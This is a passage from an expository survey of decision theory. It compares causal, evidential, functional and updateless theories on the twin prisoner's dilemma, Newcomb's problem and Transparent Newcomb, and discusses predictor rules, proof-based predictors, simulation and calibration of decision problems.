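| Updateless CDT | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | Cooperate |

Neither Newcomb's problem nor the twin prisoner's dilemma includes an observation, so updatelessness makes no difference to EDT or FDT. Updateless CDT is the only theory that one-boxes and defects against its twin.

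### The twin dilemma with two drawings

Soares and Fallenstein use the payoffs given earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0, from defecting alone down to cooperating alone). Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates on the supposition that the agent cooperates, and e the probability that it cooperates on the supposition that the agent defects. Then the agent's expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 2c
- Defecting: 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e

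Cooperating is better exactly when c exceeds e by more than one half. The graph determines c and e.

In the physical graph, each machine compiles the shared source code into a policy of its own:

```
source code --> agent's policy --> agent's move --> payoff
source code --> twin's policy  --> twin's move  --> payoff
```

Intervening on the agent's policy changes the compiled code on one machine. The twin's policy isn't downstream of that change, so c and e both equal some fixed probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

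In the logical graph, a single node stands above both moves:

```
output of the shared program --> agent's move --> payoff
output of the shared program --> twin's move  --> payoff
```

Intervening on this node changes both moves, so c is 1 and e is 0. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates. The payoff formulas and the do-operation are the same as before, and only the graph has changed. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal model must specify, for each variable, how to measure it and how to intervene on it. The phrase "the agent's policy" does not specify how to intervene.

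Even the physical graph can yield cooperation if the agent intervenes further upstream. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself just before somebody copies it. It makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it can only rewrite itself after the copying, it sees no reason to, although its preferences are the same. Soares and Fallenstein count this dependence on timing against CDT. But many decision theorists hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Neal compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem and defends CDT's advice not to cooperate.

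Updateless CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem also depends on how the graph is drawn. It one-boxes because MacDermott and colleagues draw a physical arrow from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's. But if the predictor compiles and runs her own copy of the agent's source code, much as in the universe program U, then her copy, like the twin, has no physical arrow to it from the agent's policy, and updateless CDT two-boxes.

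### Where the logical arrows come from

An agent needs different evidence to apply each of these theories. For EDT, the agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they observe, do and receive. For CDT, an experimenter could assign acts at random, provided that no predictor could foresee the assignment. Updateless CDT requires a similar experiment with randomly assigned decision rules. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues can't say what the experiment would be, even in principle, and they concede that the theory has "an epistemic problem". Levinstein and Soares also acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that fully specifying FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

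Soares and Fallenstein's graphical version of updateless decision theory lacks a method for constructing the graph it uses. Given a graph, the procedure is simple. It sets the node for the agent's algorithm to each available policy in turn, propagates the change through the graph, and returns the policy with the highest expected utility. But an accurate description of the world is about molecules or transistors, so whoever draws the graph has to find the algorithms in that description, including any disguised copies of the agent.

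Finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they want has arrows to the opponent's move from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable. The opponent then cooperates with probability 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if it defects, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Without the arrow from the algorithm, the opponent's chance of cooperating is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent defects. Other opponents may rely on a rough model of the agent, or run programs that correlate with the agent's without ever referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule for how much a change at the agent's node should affect these opponents' moves.

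Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator true(φ), which takes an agent's beliefs and returns what those beliefs would be in a scenario where the mathematical sentence φ holds. They don't know how to define it, so they supply a graph and reuse do(). The graph should include what they call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two systems that compute the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if nothing connects their histories. If both happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because the second would still be pink if the first had been green.

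Whether two systems compute the same function is clear enough for calculators, but much less clear for two people who have read the same book on decision theory, because the answer depends on how finely one describes their reasoning. People can draw the arrow or leave it out depending on whether they already think the two should cooperate, and the calculation will then give the a verdict that matches their view. In such cases the graph provides no independent support for the verdict. This objection has little force for exact copies, because their outputs must match. One can even find the connection between exact copies without a graph, as two FairBots do when they prove that they will both cooperate.

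### Two attempts to supply the missing account

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT rarely needs impossible suppositions. "If the agent's decision function returned one-boxing" may be about one particular mathematical function, which couldn't have returned anything else, or about whichever function the agent runs, which might have been a different one. Kocurek, who defends CDT, thinks the second reading still yields FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion case. The two readings coincide only for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would remain certain whatever the function returned. Few people meet this condition, though a program with access to its source code might.

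Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses, so to make the prediction match, the agent must imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently. The proposal was meant to avoid that supposition. Kocurek's reading faces the same difficulty, because one still has to say whether the predictor's model, or the twin, would have changed along with the agent. Kocurek grants that there is no established method for discovering such dependencies, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs lead to the highest payoffs in typical problems. That might work well in practice, but the agents would be selecting the arrows for their payoffs instead of deriving them from a description of the problem.

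*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define both the graph and the intervention. It starts from Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues an agent from the desert only if she predicts that it will pay her once they reach town. In town, the agent has already observed its rescue, which is downstream of its decision to pay in the logical graph. In an ordinary causal graph, an agent can't observe the effects of its decision before making it, because effects come after the act. The logical version of do() must therefore first make the agent forget its observations of downstream nodes, then cut the arrows into the decision and condition on the decision. Otherwise the agent takes its rescue as given and keeps the money.

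The recipe for the graph is to start with "an intuitive guess", check whether the independences it implies hold under the agent's own probabilities, and revise it if they don't. But several graphs can fit the same probabilities and still give different results under intervention, as with rain and wet pavements. According to the post, a sufficiently rich set of variables should usually settle the direction of an arrow.

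The check also fails once the agent knows the facts, because probabilities of zero and one show no dependence. One remedy is to use an earlier day of a logical inductor, but this raises the familiar question of how early. Another is to count two facts as dependent if a joint proof is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. A commenter objected that this could detect only positive dependence, since a proof of one fact never makes the other harder to prove. The post's author accepts that a proper formalisation would have to eliminate the initial guess.

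### Updateless EDT as a substitute

MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using updateless EDT, which needs only a joint distribution that includes the agent's decision rule and no logical arrows. They consider it "probably an adequate substitute for FDT".

A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein illustrates the appeal of causal interventions. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly demands $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the demand. If the program uses EDT, it reasons that paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.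 It therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Updateless EDT compares policies from before the message. If the program's policy tells it nothing about the scandal, the expected losses are:

- Paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

So it refuses, and nobody has to decide which logical facts depend on which.

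MacDermott and colleagues expect updateless EDT to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Troll Bridge is harder to reconcile with this expectation. The agent observes nothing in that problem, so updateless EDT refuses to cross, as EDT does, while FDT can cross if it is given a suitable graph. Updateless EDT doesn't have to justify logical arrows, but it also can't leave out a connection that its probabilities contain. It also shares EDT's difficulty with conditioning on events of probability zero, because an agent that knows its own decision rule gives every other rule probability zero.

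### Causal decision theory under deterministic laws

CDT needs choices of this kind too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a graph with one node for "the agent's act" leaves out the transistors that produce the act, and so can't easily represent an agent that might overheat if it computes for too long. The deeper problem is what to hold constant when the act changes. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws fix everything the agent does. For the agent to have acted otherwise, either the laws or the distant past would have had to be different.

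McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* examines two bets devised by Arif Ahmed that exploit this. It starts from the version of CDT that Stalnaker suggested. Causal decision theorists usually follow David Lewis in working out what would result from an act. Lewis held the past fixed until just before the act and allowed a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, to bring the act about.

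In the first case, the agent is almost certain that L, a statement of the laws, is true. The agent must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and a bet that pays $1 if L is false. Suppose L is true and the agent wins by betting on it. On Lewis's account, betting the other way would have taken a miracle, so L would have been false and the other bet would have won too. Betting against L therefore never does worse than betting on it, and CDT permits it even though the agent is almost certain that L is true.

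In the second case, H is a statement about the distant past. Given the laws, H determines that the agent takes the first bet, and its falsity determines that the agent takes the second:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Second bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

With the past held fixed, the second bet is $9 better in either column, so CDT recommends it. Yet the agent is almost certain it will win $1 if it takes the first bet and lose $1 if it takes the second. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that the same reasoning supports both two-boxing and the second bet, which gives two-boxers a reason to accept the bet. McNamara, who also defends two-boxing, finds the second bet absurd and thinks the two problems differ.

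A graph with a node for L gives a sensible answer in the first case, because intervening on the bet leaves the probability of L unchanged. But the intervention changes the act while holding both the laws and the past fixed, a combination that determinism rules out. In the second case, a graph with an arrow from H to the bet still recommends the losing bet.

McNamara proposes letting the context determine what to hold fixed. If the question at issue is whether L is true, supposing a different act shouldn't change the answer. An example by the philosopher Cian Dorr independently supports this. Frank has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true. Lewis's account implausibly implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career a mistake. But to apply CDT, someone must now specify which questions matter in a given decision,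 just as someone must specify the arrows in a graph.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a committed two-boxer, says of the choice between different laws and a different past that "every answer leads to trouble". *Why would you do that?* (Schwarz 2019) adds a puzzle about motives. Someone who stays away from a cliff edge because of a fear of heights may want to evaluate walking to it, but neither of two ways of supposing the walk gives the situation they want to evaluate. If the supposition also removes the fear, the walk looks too attractive. If the fear remains, the walk must result from some glitch in the brain, and the walker would presumably turn round at once and seek medical advice.

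These problems are less serious for CDT than the missing logical arrows are for FDT. Experiments can establish many ordinary causal connections, and few decisions depend on whether the laws of nature hold.

### Sjölander's measure of performance

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both sides declare winners without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. The paper proposes a measure of performance within structural equation models, in which a function sets each variable from its causes and a random error term. An agent is one assignment of values to all the error terms, and a population is a distribution over such assignments. Replacing the equation for the act with a fixed value has the same effect as do().

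Sjölander separates these facts from the agent's own model of them. Using that model, an EDT agent chooses the act whose takers have the highest average utility, and a CDT agent chooses the act that would give the highest average utility if everyone took it. Sjölander adds personal decision theory, which chooses the act that would give this particular agent the highest utility. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed it on the whole population, perhaps through education.

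The optimality results assume that each theory's followers have correct models of the quantities their theory uses, and that the theory affects utility only through the act. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. Suppose 60% of people would be well off only if they smoked and 40% only if they didn't. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke and 60% would be well off, whereas all of them would be well off if they followed personal decision theory.

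The first assumption is much more demanding for personal decision theory than for the other two. A correct model for CDT contains population averages, but a correct model for personal decision theory specifies exactly what each agent would get from each act. An agent with this information can pick the best act, much as Fallenstein's agent does once it has a true axiom about what each act leads to. The theorem therefore shows the value of the extra information more than the merit of the rule.

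Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the agent's decision theory influences the prediction. Sjölander includes an arrow for this influence. CDT and personal decision theory two-box, and EDT one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the amount in the small box and z the amount in the large one, and let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. When EDT one-boxes, CDT outperforms it exactly when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts.

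If the predictor remains 99% accurate whichever theory the policy-maker imposes, Δ is 0.98, and EDT agents average $990,000 against $11,000 for CDT agents. If the arrow is missing, Δ is zero and CDT agents average $1,000 more than EDT agents. Sjölander suggests that the arrow belongs in the graph if the predictor uses things that a decision theory could alter, such as eye movements or neural activity. A predictor who uses only age and sex would not detect a change of theory.

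The measure also depends on what one chooses to intervene on. Sjölander compares the variable for the agent's decision theory to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem both are upstream of the prediction. Changing the theory before the prediction is made is a sensible test for someone deciding which theory to teach. But a causal decision theorist already facing the boxes can accept every figure and still object that the relevant intervention is on the act.

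## Transparent Newcomb and the rule the predictor follows

A causal graph of Newcomb's problem has to show what the prediction depends on. This is harder to decide in Transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are transparent, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts and can choose accordingly. For example, it might take only the large box if that box is full, and both boxes if it is empty. The rule "the predictor fills the box if she predicts one-boxing" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether she must predict one-boxing when the agent sees a full box, an empty box, or both.

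### Four policies and four rules

A policy specifies one act for a full box and one for an empty box, so there are four policies that don't involve chance. The predictor could fill the large box exactly when she predicts that:

- the agent would one-box if it saw the box full (the full-box rule)
- the agent would one-box if it saw the box empty (the empty-box rule)
- the agent would one-box whatever it saw (the either-way rule)
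- the agent will in fact one-box (the actual-act rule)

If she is never wrong, the policies pay:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Either-way rule | Actual-act rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | No consistent outcome |
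| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the first three rules, the agent's policy determines both whether the predictor fills the box and what the agent then does. One possible policy is to one-box only if the box is empty. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills the box for an agent with this policy, because the agent would one-box if it saw an empty box. The agent then sees a full box and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. Under the full-box rule, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the same agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

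Each of the two policies that ignore the contents earns the same amount under every rule, so comparing only those two doesn't show why the rule matters. Updateless choice is often described as leaving the $1,000 behind even when the other box is empty. Under the either-way rule this is right, because an agent that would take the $1,000 when the other box is empty never gets the million. It is also right under the empty-box rule, although the agent should then take both boxes if it sees the million. Under the full-box rule, leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains nothing, because the predictor never considers what the agent would do in that case.

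Most statements of the problem, including Arbital's online reference entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* and the paper *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), use the full-box rule. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that if the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, the agent loses nothing by taking the $1,000. This breaks the tie at the top of the full-box column. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent that always one-boxes averages $990,000, and one that one-boxes only if the box is full averages $990,010. One-boxing on a full box has a higher average than two-boxing on it whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 0.50025, slightly below the threshold of 0.5005 in the opaque version.

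The rules also differ in when the agent makes its sacrifice. Under the full-box rule, a successful agent leaves a visible $1,000 behind every time it wins the million. Parfit's hitchhiker has this structure, because the driver asks for payment after the rescue. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy requires the agent to leave with nothing when the box is empty, but if the predictor is perfect, this never happens. If she is right 99% of the time, it happens about once in a hundred games, and the agent still averages $990,990. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a similar case, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay. A company with a policy of refusing therefore almost never has to refuse.

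### The cycle in the actual-act rule

Let p be the sentence "the large box is full". Under the actual-act rule, p must be true exactly when the agent one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes exactly when the box is full, this condition becomes p ↔ p, which holds whether the box is full or empty. If it one-boxes exactly when the box is empty, the condition becomes p ↔ ¬p, which can't hold. Ordinary policies therefore produce both of the ways a circular definition can fail.

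MacDermott and colleagues trace the trouble to what the predictor predicts. The agent sees the contents, so the act depends on the prediction. If the prediction also depends on the act, the graph contains a cycle, and no acyclic causal graph can represent the problem:

```
act --> prediction --> act
```

If the prediction instead depends on the agent's decision rule, the cycle disappears:

```
decision rule --> prediction --> act
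decision rule -----------------> act
```

One can now combine any account of how the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule with any account of how the act depends on the prediction. The predictor's full-box, empty-box and either-way rules all fit this pattern, because the agent's decision rule determines what it would do on seeing a particular box.

MacDermott and colleagues add that the difficulty isn't fundamentally about causation. Suppose someone claims only that 99% of one-boxers had a full box and 99% of two-boxers had an empty one. An agent that one-boxes when the box is empty and two-boxes when it's full falsifies this statistical claim, because its act never matches the contents, no matter who fills the box or why.

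The cycle also appears when one writes the problem as a program. The agent program A now takes what it sees as an input:

```
def U():
    full = (A("full") == 1)                  # full-box rule
    act  = A("full" if full else "empty")    # the choice
    return (1000000 if full else 0) + (1000 if act == 2 else 0)
```

Changing the first line to test A("empty") gives the empty-box rule, and changing it to test both calls gives the either-way rule. The actual-act rule would require the first line to be `full = (act == 1)`, but `act` has no value until the second line runs, and the second line depends on `full`.

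The program also shows in what sense Transparent Newcomb is fair. Under the full-box rule, an agent that always one-boxes gets the million, while one that one-boxes only if the box is empty gets nothing. Both agents end up one-boxing, so the payoff depends on more than the act itself. But it depends only on what the agent would do for each input, so two agents with the same policy always receive the same amount.

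One could keep the actual-act rule by letting the predictor randomize. Suppose she fills the box with probability f, equal to the probability that the agent will one-box. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty does so with probability 1 − f, so there is now a solution, with f equal to one half, and the agent averages $500,500. The predictor's probabilities are correct, but the contents never match what the agent does, so this repair gives up the accurate prediction central to the story.

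### Banning the awkward policies

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the actual-act rule but bars an agent from taking any boxes if its dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. This excludes the agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, either prediction would come true, so Meacham stipulates that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty.

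These two stipulations settle the last column of the table. The three remaining policies pay $1,000,000, $1,000 and $1,000, as they do under the either-way rule. If the predictor were generous instead of stingy, they would pay what they do under the full-box rule. So even with the ban, whether an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full becomes rich depends on the predictor's temperament, which Meacham specifies in a footnote.

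The ban does no harm in Meacham's argument, because the theories it compares never recommend the excluded policy of one-boxing only if the box is empty. It is less attractive as a general solution. The excluded policy looks pointlessly contrary under the actual-act rule, but it is the best policy under the empty-box rule, so a sensible agent might follow it. MacDermott and colleagues' solution lets every agent play and gives each one a definite payoff.

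### A predictor who looks for a proof

Another way to remove the cycle is to have the predictor act on proofs. Suppose she fills the box if PA proves that the agent will in fact one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. This looks like the actual-act rule, but p now depends on what is provable about the agent's act instead of on the act itself. Assuming that PA is sound, the four policies turn out as follows:

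1. If the agent always one-boxes, PA proves this from its code. The box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
2. If the agent always two-boxes, PA can't prove that it one-boxes. The box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.
3. If the agent one-boxes only if the box is full, it one-boxes exactly when p is true, so p ↔ □p. By Löb's theorem PA proves p, so the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000.
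4. If the agent one-boxes only if the box is empty, then p ↔ □¬p. If PA proved ¬p, p would be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA doesn't prove ¬p, the box is empty, and the agent one-boxes and gets $0.

These are the payoffs in the full-box column, so for these policies, looking for a proof that the agent will one-box gives the same result as asking what it would do in front of a full box.

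The result depends on what the predictor does when she finds no proof. Suppose she instead fills the box unless PA proves that the agent will two-box, and let p mean that the box is full. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, ¬p ↔ □¬p. By Löb's theorem, the box is now empty, and the agent gets $1,000. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty, p ↔ ¬□p, so p is a Gödel sentence, true but unprovable. The box is therefore full, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The other two policies pay the same as before, so all four payoffs now match those under the empty-box rule. For the same reason, two FairBots switch from cooperation to defection when their default action is reversed.

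The predictor can be wrong even when the payoffs are definite. In case 4, she leaves the box empty because she can't prove that the agent will one-box, and the agent then one-boxes. If the default is reversed, she fills the box and the same agent two-boxes. She is wrong only about this policy, for which the actual-act rule has no solution and no predictor could be right.

### What updating changes

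The rule determines which policy pays best. Whether an agent follows that policy depends on how it treats its observation.

An EDT or CDT agent sees what is in the boxes before it chooses. If it sees $1,000,000, it can have that sum or $1,001,000, and if it sees an empty box, it can have nothing or $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so the agent always two-boxes and gets $1,000 under every rule in the table. This argument works for EDT only if the predictor occasionally errs. If she were perfect, two-boxing in front of a full box would have probability zero, and an EDT agent couldn't condition on it. Arbital stipulates a small error rate to avoid this distraction.

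Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time under the full-box rule, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that EDT and CDT agents average $11,000. An agent committed to one-boxing if the box is full averages $990,010. (A footnote derives the first figure from $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, which would give $10,990. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, so $11,000 is correct.)

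Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a transparent version of Newcomb's problem to show that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT as well as CDT. As Meacham describes the case, both theories recommend taking both boxes, and agents who follow them usually leave with $1,000. In his description, an agent that takes only the large box whatever it sees usually leaves with $1 million.

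#### Two ways to use an observation

MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories. In front of a full box, EDT, CDT and updateful FDT two-box, while the three updateless theories one-box. An agent that compares decision rules instead of acts will still two-box if it takes the full box as given, because rules that two-box then earn $1,000 more.

Arbital, by contrast, says that timeless decision theory one-boxes even without an updateless component. The verdicts differ because the two calculations use the observation differently. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for updateful FDT holds the observed contents fixed while the act varies, so the million stays in the box. In Arbital's version, the agent first uses the observation to learn about its situation and then supposes that its algorithm had returned "take both". The contents depend on the algorithm's output, so the box would then have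 been empty, even though the agent can see that it is full.

This second method doesn't replace updateless choice in general. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has seen how a coin landed, and the coin doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output therefore doesn't change how the coin landed, so the agent refuses to pay.

An agent that acts on proofs faces the same choice about how to use its input. Suppose it searches for proofs about the program U under the full-box rule, and its input is "full". Modal UDT uses the input only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. PA proves that returning 1 for "full" leads to $1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to at most $1,000, so modal UDT one-boxes. An agent could instead add "the box is full" to PA as an axiom. It can then prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, the best outcome on its list, so it returns 2.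 The predictor's call to A returns the same answer, so she leaves the box empty. The axiom was false because the agent received "full" in a call that was only part of the prediction.

#### Committing before looking

An agent that updates can still get the million if it commits itself early enough, for example by leaving a deposit. Before seeing the boxes, the agent hands over $1,001, which it loses if it takes both boxes when the large one is full. Two-boxing in front of a full box then leaves it $1 worse off than one-boxing, so it one-boxes without any change to its decision theory.

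MacDermott and colleagues write that both EDT and CDT agents would accept a binding commitment of this kind. For a CDT agent, this is true only if the commitment comes before the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor who predicts the agent's choice before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence that prediction by committing, so it sees no reason to give up the $1,000. An EDT agent would still commit, because doing so is good news about the contents.

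Even the EDT agent one-boxes only if there is a time when it doesn't yet know what is in the box. Meacham considers an agent whose initial beliefs already include the contents. This agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich, so it two-boxes even if it can bind itself. Updateless choice also needs a prior that doesn't include the observation, because otherwise the agent has no earlier beliefs to choose from.

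Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this principle, EDT's loss in Transparent Newcomb wouldn't count against it. Meacham argues against the principle, and without it the losses of both EDT and CDT count against them.

According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, critics of FDT judge the act in the situation that has arisen, defenders judge the policy across all the situations that might have arisen, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which side is correct. A commenter replied that both can be right, because a rational policy can include acts that are irrational when the agent has to perform them. This reconciles the two sides but leaves open which assessment an agent in front of a full box should act on.

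### Sampling the agent's response

Slepnev's sampling method, from *How to formalize predictors*, replaces the predictor with an extra copy of the player's decision. In the transparent version, this copy belongs to the information set "seeing both boxes filled". An information set is a group of points in a game that the player can't tell apart. This one contains the sampled decision and the real one, so the player must one-box with the same probability at both.

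Let r be that probability, and suppose that the player takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. The sample fills the box with probability r. The player then gets the million plus, with probability 1 − r, the extra $1,000. Otherwise the box is empty and the player gets $1,000. The average is:

r × ($1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − r)) + (1 − r) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × r + $1,000 × (1 − r²)

The average payoff is largest at r = 1, so the player one-boxes for certain. At r = ½ the average is $500,750, which is $250 more than in the opaque version, because a player who can see that the box is empty always takes the $1,000.

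The method yields the updateless answer because it evaluates a strategy from the start of the game. It also covers the empty-box rule, which requires sampling the decision at a different information set, and the either-way rule, which requires sampling it at both. The actual-act rule doesn't fit, because the information set to sample at would depend on the result of the sample.

Sampling also blocks a way of profiting from a predictor who foresees everything. Arbital describes an agent that has until evening to choose. It resolves that if it sees a full box, it will one-box only if the S&P 500 rises that day. A predictor who can foresee the choice must have foreseen the market too. A full box in the morning is therefore evidence that the index will rise, and the agent can buy call options, which could earn it more than the million. If the predictor draws an independent sample instead, a full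 box gives the agent no information about how that day will end.

### An agent that may be simulated

If the predictor simulates the agent in detail, an agent that sees a full box can't infer that the box is real, because the agent may be the simulation. Neal uses this kind of uncertainty to argue that CDT recommends one-boxing in the opaque version. In the transparent version, the effect of this uncertainty depends on which scenes the predictor simulates.

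Under the full-box rule, the predictor simulates the agent in front of a full box. Suppose the agent sees a full box and cares equally about the real agent's money whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box, and the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, provided that it one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of being simulated exceeds one in a thousand. If that probability is one half, one-boxing gains $499,000 on average.

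EDT gives the same advice for a different reason. If the simulation is exact, no real agent two-boxes in front of a full box, because its simulation would have two-boxed too and the real box would be empty. Two-boxing in front of a full box is therefore evidence that the agent is simulated and that the real agent will get only $1,000, while one-boxing is evidence that the real agent will get $1,000,000.

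An agent that sees an empty box under this rule knows the scene is real, because the predictor simulates only the other scene, so the agent takes the $1,000. Under the empty-box rule, the agent one-boxes when it sees an empty box, because the scene may be simulated, and takes both boxes when it sees a full one, because that scene must be real. It gets $1,001,000. Under both rules, an agent that updates on everything it sees ends up with the best policy in the table, because it can no longer be sure that the real box matches the one it sees.

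This doesn't always work under the either-way rule. If the predictor runs one simulation for each scene, she fills the box only if both simulated agents one-box. A CDT agent that expects the other simulation to two-box has no reason to one-box, since the real box will be empty whatever it does. The real agent gets the million if each simulated agent expects the other to one-box, because both then do so, but gets $1,000 if each expects the other to two-box. The updateless agent avoids this coordination problem by choosing its responses to both scenes at once.

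The argument also depends on what the agent wants. A simulated agent that cares only about its own experiences gains nothing from making a real agent rich. If it would get to enjoy the imaginary money for a while, it should take both boxes, so a real agent with the same preferences will find the large box empty.

Finally, the agent must be unable to tell whether it is simulated or real. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers an agent that can detect the simulation, and its best policy is to one-box if it is simulated and two-box if it is real. Under the full-box rule this agent gets $1,001,000, a payoff that doesn't appear in that column. The program U rules this out by giving A the input "full" in both calls. If A could tell the simulated scene from the real one, it would have three possible inputs instead of two, and the table of four policies would be incomplete.

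## Whether the agent could be in the problem, and could learn it

If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb is perfect and follows the full-box rule, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. A problem that begins "you see a million dollars" can therefore only happen to an agent that would take one box. Demski argues that a decision problem should include an account of how an agent gets into it, and that some famous problems have no such account.

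### Beliefs that fit the agent's own behaviour

In Demski's terms, a decision point consists of an agent's beliefs, preferences and options. A decision procedure is a function from decision points to acts. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a result, possibly with some randomness. The result can depend on what the procedure would do at several decision points, but not on the procedure's code. The universe program for Transparent Newcomb is roughly of this kind, though it doesn't specify what the agent believes when the agent is queried.

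With this definition, we can put a procedure into a problem and check whether the beliefs it was given match what happens. The smoking lesion fails this check for CDT. Suppose half of the people who would enjoy smoking have the lesion. The agent believes that, among these people, 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers have it. CDT tells all of them to smoke. If they all follow CDT, there are no abstainers, and half of the smokers have the lesion. An agent that knows it follows CDT must therefore doubt the statistics or doubt that they apply to agents like itself.

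The lesion could still produce the statistics by making people want to smoke. But an agent that knows what it wants would then have learned about the lesion from its desire, so smoking would give it no further evidence. EDT would therefore recommend smoking too. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT.

Newcomb's problem passes the same check. A CDT agent that knows it two-boxes expects the large box to be empty and is right 99% of the time. It averages $11,000, and false beliefs can't explain this poor result.

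Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies are accurate when that procedure is in it, and he offers two definitions:

- **Observation calibration.** Each time the problem consults the procedure, it supplies an observation. The beliefs must equal the true probabilities given that observation. If the observation has probability zero, there is no requirement.
- **Subjective-state calibration.** The agent's whole state of belief counts as what it observes. The beliefs must match the true distribution over the cases in which that state occurs, including cases in which a predictor only imagines it.

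The definitions differ on powerful predictors. To apply the full-box rule to a two-boxer, the predictor has to consider what the two-boxer would do in front of a full box, which the two-boxer will never see. Observation calibration allows this because the observation has probability zero. Subjective-state calibration rules it out because the imagined agent is sure that the box is full when the real box is empty. To satisfy this second condition, the predictor would have to imagine an agent that believes only that the box looks full and assigns the correct probability to being imaginary. Like the possibly simulated agents in Transparent Newcomb, this agent may find the best act without being updateless.

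Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Almost any problem that satisfies subjective-state calibration can be rewritten to satisfy observation calibration, while the reverse seems to require weaker predictors. He could still imagine the two definitions turning out to be equivalent. Subjective-state calibration also has the odd consequence that a predictor can make a calibrated problem miscalibrated just by imagining a scene, even if it does nothing as a result.

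If one accepts observation calibration and ranks procedures by their average payoff, updateless choice is optimal in every such problem. But the updateless agent needs a prior, which the problem doesn't provide, so no single updateless procedure is optimal in all of them. CDT and EDT need only what is in the decision point, including causal information in the case of CDT. However, accurate beliefs give probability zero to every act the agent won't take, and EDT can't condition on an act with probability zero. Demski's preferred remedy is to have the agent take each act with at least a tiny probability.

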